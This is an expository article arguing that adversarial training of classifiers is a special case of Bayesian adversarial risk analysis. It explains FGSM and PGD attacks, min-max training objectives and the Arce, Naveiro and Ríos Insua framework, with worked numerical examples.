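# Adversarial training as a special case of Bayesian attacker modeling

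## What are adversarial training and Bayesian attacker modeling?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do less harm. During training, the developer searches for the most damaging small change to each training input, then adjusts the model to give the right answer on the changed input. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, and it is the most prominent defense applied during training. Bayesian attacker modeling comes from another field, the statistical study of decisions against an intelligent opponent. The defender does not know what the attacker will do, so she assigns probabilities to his possible attacks and picks the defense that does best on average under those probabilities.

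Adversarial training prepares for the worst attack, while Bayesian attacker modeling prepares for the likely ones. Three statisticians in Madrid argue that the first is a special case of the second.

In what follows the defender is the party that trains the classifier, and the attacker is the party that alters its inputs after training. (Attackers can also corrupt the training data itself, but that is a separate problem.)

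### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each possible label $y$. The adjustable numbers inside the model, its parameters $\theta$, determine those probabilities, written $p(y \mid x, \theta)$. Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the negative log-likelihood,

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x, \theta).$$

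The loss is 0 if the model gives the correct label probability 1, about 0.7 if it gives probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives 0.01. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the training data small.

A small average loss protects poorly against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they allowed a larger change, up to a quarter of the range from black to white. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Rios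 Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a similar attack to reduce a simple network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99% to 62%. In their illustration, the classifier reads an altered "2" as a "7", although any person would still read it as a "2".

Goodfellow and his coauthors argue that such small changes matter because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. A linear model scores an input by multiplying each of its $n$ values by a weight and adding up the results. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, and images have many.

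### The min-max problem

A defender first has to decide which of these changes to train against. The usual choice is a perturbation ball, the set of all altered inputs within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The norm defines how that distance is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any one pixel, so the ball holds every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm measures ordinary straight-line distance, and under it the attacker can concentrate a bigger change on a few pixels.

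With the ball in place, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, \, x+\delta, \, y) \, \Big].$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, so $x+\delta$ ranges over the perturbation ball around $x$. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, meaning the largest loss the attacker can cause for this input and label with any permitted change while the parameters are held fixed. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the worst-case loss over inputs and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (in practice, over the training set). The outer minimum is over the parameters, which the defender chooses to make this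 average as small as possible.

The order of the operations implies assumptions about the attack. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, each input gets its own worst change. Because the maximum is also inside the minimum, the attacker responds to the parameters the defender has chosen, which assumes that the attacker can see the model. The expectation averages over data but not over attacks, so only the worst attack on each input contributes to the loss.

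If the worst-case loss at an input is small enough, the defender is guaranteed that no change to that input inside the ball will fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the ball. Mądry and his coauthors chose the $\ell_\infty$ ball as a stand-in for inputs that look the same to a person, and left better notions of similarity to future work.

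### Searching for the worst input: FGSM and PGD

Computing the inner maximum exactly takes too long for a neural network of practical size, so defenders approximate it, usually with one of two methods.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step. Goodfellow and his coauthors derived it by treating the loss as if it were linear near $x$, so that a change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\delta^\top \nabla_x L$, where the gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the best the attacker can do is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

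$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and a linear score, this is exact. With labels $y = \pm 1$, weights $w$ and offset $b$, the worst-case loss is $\log\big(1 + \exp(\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w^\top x + b))\big)$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attack subtracts $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ from the classifier's margin, $y(w^\top x + b)$. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic model that distinguished threes from sevens, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

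A deep network is only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, PGD for short, takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and checks after each that it is still in the ball:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves a point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The search often begins at a random point in the ball, and the attacker can repeat it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result.

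There is no proof that PGD finds the true maximum, only experimental evidence. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the end points lay far apart, so the ball seems to contain many distinct attacks that are about equally bad. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) mentions attacks that search the ball by other means and get past defenses built on PGD.

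For each batch of training data, the defender runs PGD against the current parameters, replaces the original inputs with the altered ones, and takes an ordinary training step on them. This step changes the parameters, so she has to compute new attacks for the next batch. Mądry's group reported more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The training is slow, requires larger networks, and often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

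### Adversarial risk analysis

The Bayesian tradition starts from a different problem, which is that the defender rarely knows what her opponent wants. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) gave the field its name. A talk from the same year, *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009), described the purpose of the approach as advising only the defender, given a probabilistic description of how the attacker will behave. Later work extended the approach from terrorism to piracy at sea, cybersecurity and, from 2018, classifiers.

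The relevant version is sequential. The defender picks a defense $d$, the attacker sees it and picks an attack $a$, and an outcome $s$ follows. Each side has a utility function, which assigns a number to how much it values each outcome, and beliefs about how probable each outcome is. Averaging the defender's utility over outcomes, weighted by her beliefs, gives $\psi_D(d,a)$, her expected utility when she plays $d$ and he plays $a$. She can compute this from her own utilities and beliefs, but she doesn't know $p(a \mid d)$, the probability that he answers $d$ with $a$.

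She gets it by solving his problem for him, many times over. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, set out the procedure. The defender places a probability distribution on the attacker's utilities and beliefs and draws one combination from it. For an attacker with exactly those utilities and beliefs, she computes the attack with the highest expected utility. She repeats this for $K$ draws, and the share of draws in which attack $a$ came out best is her estimate:

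$$\hat{p}(a \mid d) = \frac{\text{number of draws in which } a \text{ is the attacker's best reply to } d}{K}.$$

After doing this for every defense, she chooses the one that maximizes $\sum_a \psi_D(d,a)\, p(a \mid d)$. The attacker optimizes perfectly in each draw, so the forecast is spread across attacks only because she doesn't know what he is optimizing.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, give an example of such distributions for a system that screens for fraud or spam. They model the attacker's gain from a successful deception with a gamma distribution, whose mean is the defender's best guess and whose variance reflects how unsure she is of it. They subtract a random cost for carrying out the attack and add a random appetite for risk. They center the attacker's estimate of his chance of being caught on the probability the classifier would actually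 assign.

To see how the procedure affects a decision, suppose a bank can install a filter for large transfers or one for frequent transfers, and a fraudster can make one large transfer or many small ones. The bank's losses, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| | One large transfer | Many small transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for large transfers | 1 | 6 |
| Filter for frequent transfers | 4 | 3 |

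The fraudster gains whatever the bank loses, but many small transfers take him some effort $c$. The bank does not know $c$ and considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. Against the first filter, he prefers small transfers when $6 - c$ exceeds 1, which is true for half of that range, so the bank expects to lose 3.5. Against the second filter, he always makes the large transfer, and the bank loses 4, so it should install the first. If the bank were certain that $c$ was 2, it would expect small transfers and a loss of 6 with the first filter, and would install the second. A bank that looked only at the worst entry in each row would also install the second.

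### Common knowledge

Standard game theory solves the sequential problem by finding an equilibrium. The defender computes the attacker's best reply $a^*(d)$ to each defense $d$, then picks the $d$ that maximizes $\psi_D(d, a^*(d))$. This requires her to know the attacker's utilities and beliefs exactly. That requirement is an instance of the common knowledge assumption, under which each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, and knows that this is known. Adversarial risk analysts think this assumption is untenable in security, where opponents work hard to conceal their goals and beliefs.

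Game theorists model uncertainty about an opponent by giving each player a private "type" and letting the other side hold probabilities over the types. The Bayes-Nash equilibrium still assumes that both sides share the same prior probabilities over types and know that they do. Banks and colleagues show that, in the sequential game, it recommends the same defense as adversarial risk analysis if the random draws are treated as types. So in this game, which is the case closest to adversarial training, the two approaches differ mainly in where the probabilities come from. When both sides move at once, the approaches can recommend different defenses. The defender must then guess what the attacker believes about her, what he believes she believes about him, and so on, until she runs out of information and uses a deliberately vague distribution.

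This approach requires someone to specify the distributions, and a bad model of the attacker leads to bad recommendations. Naveiro and colleagues observe an important consequence for classifiers of assuming common knowledge instead. If the defender knew the attacker's goals and beliefs, she could compute his attack, so that attack would have probability 1 and every other attack probability 0.

### The claim

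In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ that expresses the defender's beliefs before she sees any data. The posterior is her distribution after seeing the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed labels given $\theta$. A fully Bayesian classifier averages its predictions over the whole posterior. This takes a lot of computation for a large network, so people often keep only the posterior's highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a flat prior, which favors no parameters over any others, the MAP estimate is the $\theta$ with the lowest total negative log-likelihood, which ordinary training also minimizes. A point mass, or Dirac delta, is a distribution that puts probability one on a single outcome, so an average taken under it is the value at that outcome.

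In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) model the attacker with an attack distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, which gives the defender's probabilities for the altered input $x'$ given the original input $x$ and the model's parameters $\theta$. The defender then trains the classifier on the inputs she expects the attacker to send. They claim that adversarial training is the special case in which the defender has no uncertainty. If she puts a point mass on the worst input in the perturbation ball, starts from a flat prior and keeps only the MAP estimate of the parameters, her Bayesian training problem becomes the min-max problem of Mądry and his coauthors.

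## How does a certain, worst-case attacker turn Bayesian training into adversarial training?

The Bayesian side of the claim needs a model in which an attacker is at work during training, although nobody has attacked the training data. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, build such a model. (The title belongs to their June 2026 revision, which states the result more carefully than the version of October 2025 and changes the part about priors.)

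### The training-time model

The defender has $N$ clean training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. For each input, Arce and his coauthors add a hidden variable $x'_i$, the altered copy that an attacker would make of it. In their model, an input $x_i$ comes from some distribution of inputs, the attacker turns it into $x'_i$ with probability $p(x'_i \mid x_i, \theta)$, and the label $y_i$ comes from the classifier's own probabilities at the altered copy, $p(y_i \mid x'_i, \theta)$. The defender sees $x_i$ and $y_i$ but not $x'_i$, so she averages over it:

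$$r_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \int p(y_i \mid x'_i, \theta)\, p(x'_i \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx'_i.$$

This is the average likelihood, the probability of the correct label averaged over the attacks she thinks possible. Suppose she gives probability 0.5 to no attack on an image, 0.3 to a mild attack and 0.2 to a severe one, and the classifier gives the correct label probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in those cases. The average likelihood is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.62.

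Her posterior over the parameters is the prior times the product of these terms:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \times r_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) \times \cdots \times r_\theta(y_N \mid x_N).$$

Parameters get more weight under this posterior if they give the right labels to the inputs the attacker is likely to send. As long as her prior treats the parameters of the clean-input distribution as independent of $\theta$, that distribution drops out of the posterior, so she can train without a model of what images look like.

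The model is false as an account of where labels come from. The person who labeled a handwritten "2" looked at the clean image, when no altered copy existed. Arce and colleagues use the realistic account in a different defense, which operates after training. In that account, the label depends on the original input, the attacker alters the input afterwards, and the defender who receives $x'$ has to infer which originals could have produced it. She trains on clean data in the ordinary way, but then needs a model of clean inputs and a way to compute the probability that each of them would lead to $x'$. There is usually no formula for that probability when the attack is a long gradient search. The fictional model avoids this problem because she only has to simulate attacks during training, and afterwards she classifies each input as received.

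The fictional model also gives a different forecast from the realistic one whenever the received input leaves the defender uncertain about the original. A supplement by the same authors compares the two models on a one-dimensional linear regression, where the attacker rescales the input and adds noise. Under the realistic model, the forecast of $y$ has extra variance because the defender doesn't know the original $x$, and some of that variance remains even when the received input is 0. Under the fictional model, the forecast at 0 has only the variance from the ordinary noise in $y$.

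So the fictional model makes more sense as a description of the defender's goal than as a belief about her data. She wants parameters under which the observed labels would still be probable if an attacker had altered every input. Adversarial training is a special case of this model, not of the realistic one, in which the attacker has no influence on training.

### From the posterior to the min-max problem

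The result was Proposition 3 in the October 2025 version. Here $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_i)$ is the perturbation ball around $x_i$, and $x_i^*(\theta)$ is an input in the ball that maximizes the loss. Such an input exists if the loss is continuous and the ball includes its boundary. If several inputs tie, any of them can be used.

The defender starts by replacing her attack distribution with a point mass at $x_i^*(\theta)$, which reduces the average likelihood to a single value:

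$$r_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = p\big(y_i \mid x_i^*(\theta), \theta\big).$$

In the example above, if the severe attack is the worst one in the ball, the average likelihood falls from 0.62 to 0.1.

She puts this into the posterior and takes logarithms. Each log-likelihood is minus the loss $L$, which reaches its maximum over the ball at $x_i^*(\theta)$, so

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \log p(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{z \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_i)} L(\theta, z, y_i) + \text{constant}.$$

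She then keeps only the posterior's mode, the MAP estimate. With a flat prior, $\log p(\theta)$ drops out, which leaves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{z \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_i)} L(\theta, z, y_i).$$

Dividing by $N$ turns the sum into an average over the training set, which gives the min-max problem of Mądry and his coauthors without approximation at any step.

The algebra is short because the definition of $x_i^*(\theta)$ already includes the maximum. The same steps lead to ordinary training if the point mass is at $x_i$ itself, and to training on rotated images, a common way to enlarge a dataset, if it is at a slightly rotated copy. The proposition therefore shows that the Bayesian model can express adversarial training, and under which assumptions, but it gives no Bayesian reason to pick the worst input over any other.

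This point mass also doesn't fit the model, in which the attacker acts before the label exists because the label comes from the altered copy. The worst input depends on the label, since the most harmful change to an image labeled "2" is different from the most harmful change to the same image labeled "7". The 2026 revision deals with this by letting the attack depend on the training label, but the likelihoods then no longer add up to one. For example, if a two-class classifier's probability for class 1 ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 within the ball, the worst-case likelihoods are 0.6 for label 1 and 0.2 for label 0, which add up to 0.8.

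The product of such terms still works as a score for $\theta$, but it is not the probability of the labels under any model of how the data arose. The resulting distribution is a prior times the exponential of a negative loss. Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior and consider it a generalization of Bayesian inference. The defender could restore a proper likelihood by assuming that the attacker guesses each label from the classifier's own prediction. But when the classifier already gets an input wrong, this attacker would push the input away from the wrong label, so the defender would no longer be solving exactly the min-max problem.

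Arce and colleagues describe adversarial training as the product of "two simultaneous degeneracies", one in the attack distribution and one in the posterior. A defender can remove either one alone. If she trains against a range of attacks but keeps a single $\theta$, she is uncertain only about the attacker. If she keeps the worst-case point mass but uses the whole distribution over $\theta$, she is uncertain only about the parameters. The second case gives the robust posterior that Sabanayagam and three coauthors proposed in 2025 in work on Bayesian linear regression. That posterior assumes a very strong attacker who can choose a separate worst input for each $\theta$, whereas an attacker facing a classifier that averages over many values of $\theta$ has to use one input for all of them.

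### Priors and penalties

With a prior that isn't flat, the term $\log p(\theta)$ stays in the objective and acts as a regularizer, a penalty that favors some parameters over others however well they fit. If the prior on each parameter is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the defender minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{z \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_i)} L(\theta, z, y_i) + \frac{1}{2\tau^2} \lVert \theta \rVert_2^2.$$

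This is adversarial training with weight decay, a standard technique for keeping parameters small. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, penalizes the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. The sum over the training data grows with $N$ but the penalty does not, so the prior matters less as the dataset grows.

In logistic regression, the worst attack can have an effect that looks like the L1 penalty from a Laplace prior. But the attack subtracts $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ from the margin, inside the loss, while the prior adds a multiple of $\lVert w \rVert_1$ outside it. Once the classifier gets an input right by a wide margin, the loss on that input is close to zero with or without the attack, but the prior's penalty remains.

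Adversarial logit pairing, a method that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, uses a penalty that depends on the attack. Logits are the scores $g_\theta(x)$ that a network computes for the labels before it converts them into probabilities. The method adds

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert g_\theta(x_i) - g_\theta(x_i^*(\theta)) \big\rVert_2^2$$

to the training loss, which encourages the network to score the clean and the attacked version of an image alike. In the October 2025 version, Arce and colleagues obtained this term from the prior. That was a stretch, because a prior expresses beliefs from before the data arrived, and this penalty is a function of the training inputs. In the revision they concede that a prior should be "strictly independent of the observed data" and move the penalty, written $\Omega$, into a generalized posterior:

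$$p_\Omega(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta) \exp\Big\{ -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \mid x_i, \theta}\big[L(\theta, x'_i, y_i)\big] - \Omega(\theta, \mathcal{D}) \Big\}.$$

With the worst-case point mass, a flat prior and the mode, this gives adversarial training plus logit pairing.

They likewise treat TRADES, a 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues, as a special case. Its penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the predicted probabilities on the clean and attacked inputs are. The fit is looser here because Zhang and colleagues take the classification loss on the clean input. To reproduce their objective, the defender has to put the point mass in the first term at $x_i$ and use the attack only in the penalty. Since $\Omega$ can be any nonnegative function of the parameters and the data, the framework can accommodate almost any regularized training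 method, so the fact that it accommodates these two is weak evidence in its favor.

### Earlier forms of the argument

The observation that a Bayesian model reduces to a simpler one when the defender is certain about the attacker comes from work on spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and four coauthors published a model that *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* treats as the field's pioneering one. The defender trains a filter on email that has not been altered to evade it. The spammer, who knows the filter completely, finds the lowest-cost set of changes that will get each spam message through. The defender, who knows the spammer's costs completely, works out those changes and classifies incoming mail assuming the spammer has made them.

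Naveiro and colleagues put probabilities in place of that last assumption. A defender who receives a message $x'$ needs to know how probable it is as spam, so she sums over the originals $x$ it might have come from:

$$p(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x} p(x \to x' \mid x, \text{spam})\; p(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

Here $p(x \to x' \mid x, \text{spam})$ is her probability that the spammer would turn $x$ into $x'$, which she estimates by adversarial risk analysis. Under common knowledge, this probability can only be 1 or 0. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* concludes that, with only ones and zeros in the sum, the formula is the one in the 2004 model.

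This collapse does not lead to adversarial training, because the model is the realistic one, in which the defender trains on clean mail and reasons backward from what arrives. The point mass also does not lie on the worst input. The spammer of 2004 wants the cheapest change that gets past the filter, and gains nothing by making the filter more confident in its mistake. Full knowledge of an attacker produces a point mass, but placing it where the defender's loss is highest requires a separate assumption about the attacker's goals.

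Naveiro and colleagues also tested how wrongly assuming certainty about an attacker affects a defender's accuracy. They used 4,601 emails and a simulated spammer who could add one word to each spam message, choosing it based on how likely he thought the filter was to catch the altered message. One defender assumed exact values for the spammer's estimates, as game theory requires, and another put a probability distribution around the same values. When the spammer's actual estimates differed only slightly from the assumed ones, the two defenders did about equally well, provided the distribution was narrow. With a wide distribution, the second defender lost accuracy because it overstated the uncertainty. When the estimates differed greatly, the certain defender lost accuracy, while the uncertain one stayed above 89% in every setting.

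That comparison favored the uncertain defender because the spammer's deviations came from the type of distribution she had assumed. In a second run the deviations were uniform, and she was again more robust, with accuracy above 87% throughout. Both runs tested a spam filter that works backward from the received message, so they apply to adversarial training only by analogy.

The argument reached neural networks with Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*. They remark that adversarial training with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, corresponds to sampling the altered input from a Dirac delta at the FGSM output:

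$$p(x' \mid x) = \delta\Big(x' - \big(x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)\Big).$$

They offer no proposition to accompany the remark, and they don't derive the min-max problem from a posterior. But the remark is closer to practice than the 2025 proposition in one respect, because it puts the point mass at the input that the search returns rather than at the true maximum.

If PGD, the many-step attack, starts its search at a random point, repeated runs end at different inputs, so a point mass only approximates the distribution of attacks. The defender is in effect training on that whole distribution, although the loss hardly varied across it in tests by Mądry's group. Gallego and colleagues deliberately widen the distribution by adding noise to the search and by giving the attacker imperfect knowledge of the model.

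### What the defender has to be certain of

A point mass on the worst input contains several beliefs about the attacker, and they can fail separately.

The attacker's goals have to be the exact opposite of the defender's. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* notes that adversarial training can be written as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses, and that researchers usually take the attacker's cost function from the defender's. This is wrong for many attackers. Gallego and colleagues consider a classifier that sorts software into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs. Their attacker gains only if a malicious program passes as harmless. Making a trojan look like a virus may raise the defender's loss as much as any other change, but it doesn't benefit the attacker.

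The attacker also has to know the exact value of every model parameter, because $x_i^*(\theta)$ is the worst input for exactly that $\theta$. Gallego and colleagues call this unrealistic in security settings. An attacker who optimizes perfectly against a slightly wrong copy of the model will generally send a different input, and a defender who doesn't know which copy the attacker has can't represent the attack as a single point.

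The ball must have the right norm and radius. It implies that the attacker faces no penalty for changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ and an infinite penalty beyond it. In the work of Naveiro and colleagues, by contrast, a spammer faces a penalty for each word he changes, and the defender knows the size of that penalty only roughly. If a defender of an image classifier thought $\epsilon$ was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, she would typically have two worst inputs for each image, each with probability one half, and her training problem would no longer be the min-max problem.

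His search has to succeed, too. For a deep network, this credits him with a computation that neither side can carry out.

Finally, the attacker has to attack every input, including those he has no reason to change. In the spam models, he leaves legitimate email alone. The spam data contains 4,601 messages, of which 1,813 are spam and 2,788 are legitimate. Adversarial training would assume that he makes the worst-case change to all of them.

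If one of these beliefs is false, the defender trains on an attack she will not face. If she is unsure of one, her distribution should generally put probability on more than one attack. Mądry's group, however, valued the inner maximum for the guarantee that a small worst-case loss gives, and did not present it as a forecast. A defender can want that guarantee without expecting the worst attack, so the equivalence applies to the objective she minimizes but not necessarily to her beliefs.

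### The attack moves with the model

Each setting of the parameters faces its own worst inputs because $x_i^*(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$, so the point mass is not a fixed list of altered images, one for each training input. Arce and colleagues describe the attack distribution as the attacker's mixed strategy, or randomized plan, and distinguish it from fixed noise. A point mass on the worst input removes the randomness from that plan, so the attacker makes his best reply to whatever $\theta$ the defender chooses.

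For example, suppose each input has a label $y = \pm 1$, one strong feature equal to $y$, and ten weak features equal to $0.2y$. The classifier is linear, and the attacker can move every feature by up to 0.6. Ordinary gradient training from zero gives each weak feature 0.2 times the weight of the strong feature. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the margin on a clean input is $1 + 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 1.4$. The attacker can reduce the margin by $0.6 \times (1 + 10 \times 0.2) = 1.8$, so it can make the classifier get every input wrong.

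The defender stores these attacked inputs and trains a new classifier on them, starting from zero. In these inputs, the strong feature is $0.4y$ and each weak feature is $-0.4y$. The new weights on the strong feature and each weak feature are in the ratio 1 to $-1$, so the classifier treats a positive weak feature as evidence for the negative class. It classifies all the stored inputs correctly but misclassifies every clean input, with a margin of $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1$.

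If the attack instead responds to the weights, any nonzero weight on a weak feature lowers the worst-case margin. A weak feature with weight $v$ contributes $0.2v$ to the margin, but the attacker can subtract $0.6|v|$. Adversarial training therefore sets the weak weights to zero and relies on the strong feature. With a weight of 1 on that feature, the margin is still 0.4 under the worst attack.

In practice, the defender recomputes the attacks for each batch and then holds them fixed while she adjusts the parameters. She can do this even though a change in $\theta$ also shifts the worst input, because at a maximum the shift has no first-order effect on the loss. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and the worst input is unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with $x_i^*(\theta)$ held fixed. For other attack distributions that vary with $\theta$, the shift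 generally affects the loss to first order, and the gradient that Arce and colleagues derive for the general case accounts for the effect of the parameters on the attack as well as on the classifier.

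## How does averaging over attacks differ from training on the worst one?

A defender who thinks several attacks are possible has one loss per attack for each training input and must combine them into one score. In adversarial training, she takes the largest loss. She can instead average the losses, weighting each by the probability of its attack. The Bayesian training model strictly requires a third method, which averages the probabilities of the correct label before taking the logarithm. These scores can rank the same two models differently.

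### Two models and three scores

Suppose the defender is choosing between two models on the evidence of a single training input. She thinks the attacker will leave the input alone with probability 0.5, use attack A with probability 0.3, and use attack B with probability 0.2. The models have these losses:

| | No attack (0.5) | Attack A (0.3) | Attack B (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
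| Model 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Model 1 does well unless the attacker uses B, while model 2 is mediocre whatever he does.

The worst-case loss is 2.0 for model 1 and 1.0 for model 2, so adversarial training favors model 2. The average loss favors model 1, at 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.51 against 0.88 for model 2. To compute the exact Bayesian score, the defender converts each loss $L$ to the probability of the correct label, $e^{-L}$, averages these probabilities under her forecast, and takes minus the logarithm of the result. The probabilities are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.14 for model 1, which average to 0.73, and 0.45, 0.37 and 0.41 for model 2, which average to 0.42. The resulting scores are 0.32 and 0.88, which favor model 1 by a wider margin than the average losses do.

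The worst attack is B for model 1 but A for model 2, so no single attack produces both of the worst-case losses.

The example also shows that a low worst-case loss is different from a low worst-case error rate. With only two labels, model 2 would misclassify this input under both attacks and with no attack, because it always gives the correct label less than half the probability. Model 1 would be wrong only under B. Model 2 still has the lower worst-case loss, because it is never as confident in a wrong answer as model 1 is under B.

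### Why the scores have a fixed order

For any one model and any attack distribution,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-L}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[L] \;\le\; \max L,$$

where the expectation and the maximum are over the same attacks.

The left-hand inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function $f$ satisfies $f(\mathbb{E}[Z]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(Z)]$ for any random quantity $Z$. Setting $Z = e^{-L}$ and $f = -\log$, which is convex, gives $-\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-L}] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log e^{-L}] = \mathbb{E}[L]$. The right-hand inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Both inequalities hold for each training input, so they also hold for the sum over the training set.

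The exact Bayesian objective is therefore never higher than the average loss, which is never higher than the maximum. The exact objective equals the average only if every attack with positive probability causes the same loss. When the losses differ a little, the gap is about half their variance. The gap is 0.004 for model 2, whose losses are all close to 0.9, and 0.19 for model 1. The average equals the maximum only if all the probability is on attacks that cause the largest loss.

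If the defender takes the maximum loss over a perturbation ball but averages over a wider set of attacks, the average can exceed the maximum. This can happen with Gaussian noise, because some of it falls outside any ball.

Arce and colleagues use the left-hand inequality to make training practical. The exact objective contains the logarithm of an average, which is hard to estimate from a few simulated attacks because the obvious estimate of its gradient is a ratio of two sample averages and is biased. They instead minimize the average loss, which is an average of logarithms and avoids this bias. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is an upper bound on the exact objective.

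### How much each attack counts

The scores also differ in how strongly each attack influences the next training step. If the attack probabilities $p_k$ stay fixed while the parameters change, the gradient of the exact Bayesian score is a weighted sum of the gradients of the separate losses, with weights

$$w_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-L_j}}.$$

For model 1, attack B has a weight of 0.04 in the gradient of the exact Bayesian objective. Its weight is 0.2, its forecast probability, in the gradient of the average loss, and 1 in adversarial training. The most damaging attack therefore has the least influence on the exact Bayesian objective. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a family of exponentially weighted losses in which negative tilts suppress large losses, and this objective corresponds to a tilt of −1.

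Under Bayes' rule, the weight $w_k$ is the probability that the attacker used attack $k$, given the label. In the training-time model, the label comes from the altered copy, so if the classifier would rarely give the observed label to a copy altered by B, the label is evidence that the attacker didn't use B. This inference is valid within the model but doesn't help a defense, because real labels come from clean images and contain no information about later attacks.

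In the example, if model 1's loss under B rises from 2.0 to 10, its average loss rises from 0.51 to 2.11, and model 2 now has the lower average. Model 1's exact Bayesian score rises only from 0.32 to 0.36, and it would stay at 0.36 however large the loss became. A defender who wants protection against B therefore has a reason beyond convenience to prefer the average loss.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use similar weights, proportional to $e^{-cL}$ for a positive constant $c$, but with a different effect. They draw altered inputs from a Gaussian around the original after multiplying its density by $e^{cL}$, which makes damaging inputs more common. The weights cancel this factor, so with enough samples the defender minimizes the average loss under the original Gaussian, and the search for damaging inputs only affects how she estimates that average.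 Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir instead describe the weighted result as adversarial training that gives extreme attacks less influence.

### Where the probability concentrates

Becoming more certain about the attack doesn't necessarily move the defender's average loss toward the worst-case loss. Suppose she raises the probability of B and keeps the other two possibilities in the ratio 5 to 3. Under the average loss, model 2 becomes the better choice once B's probability reaches about 0.40. Under the exact Bayesian score, this happens only at about 0.63, because that score gives so little weight to an attack that the model handles badly.

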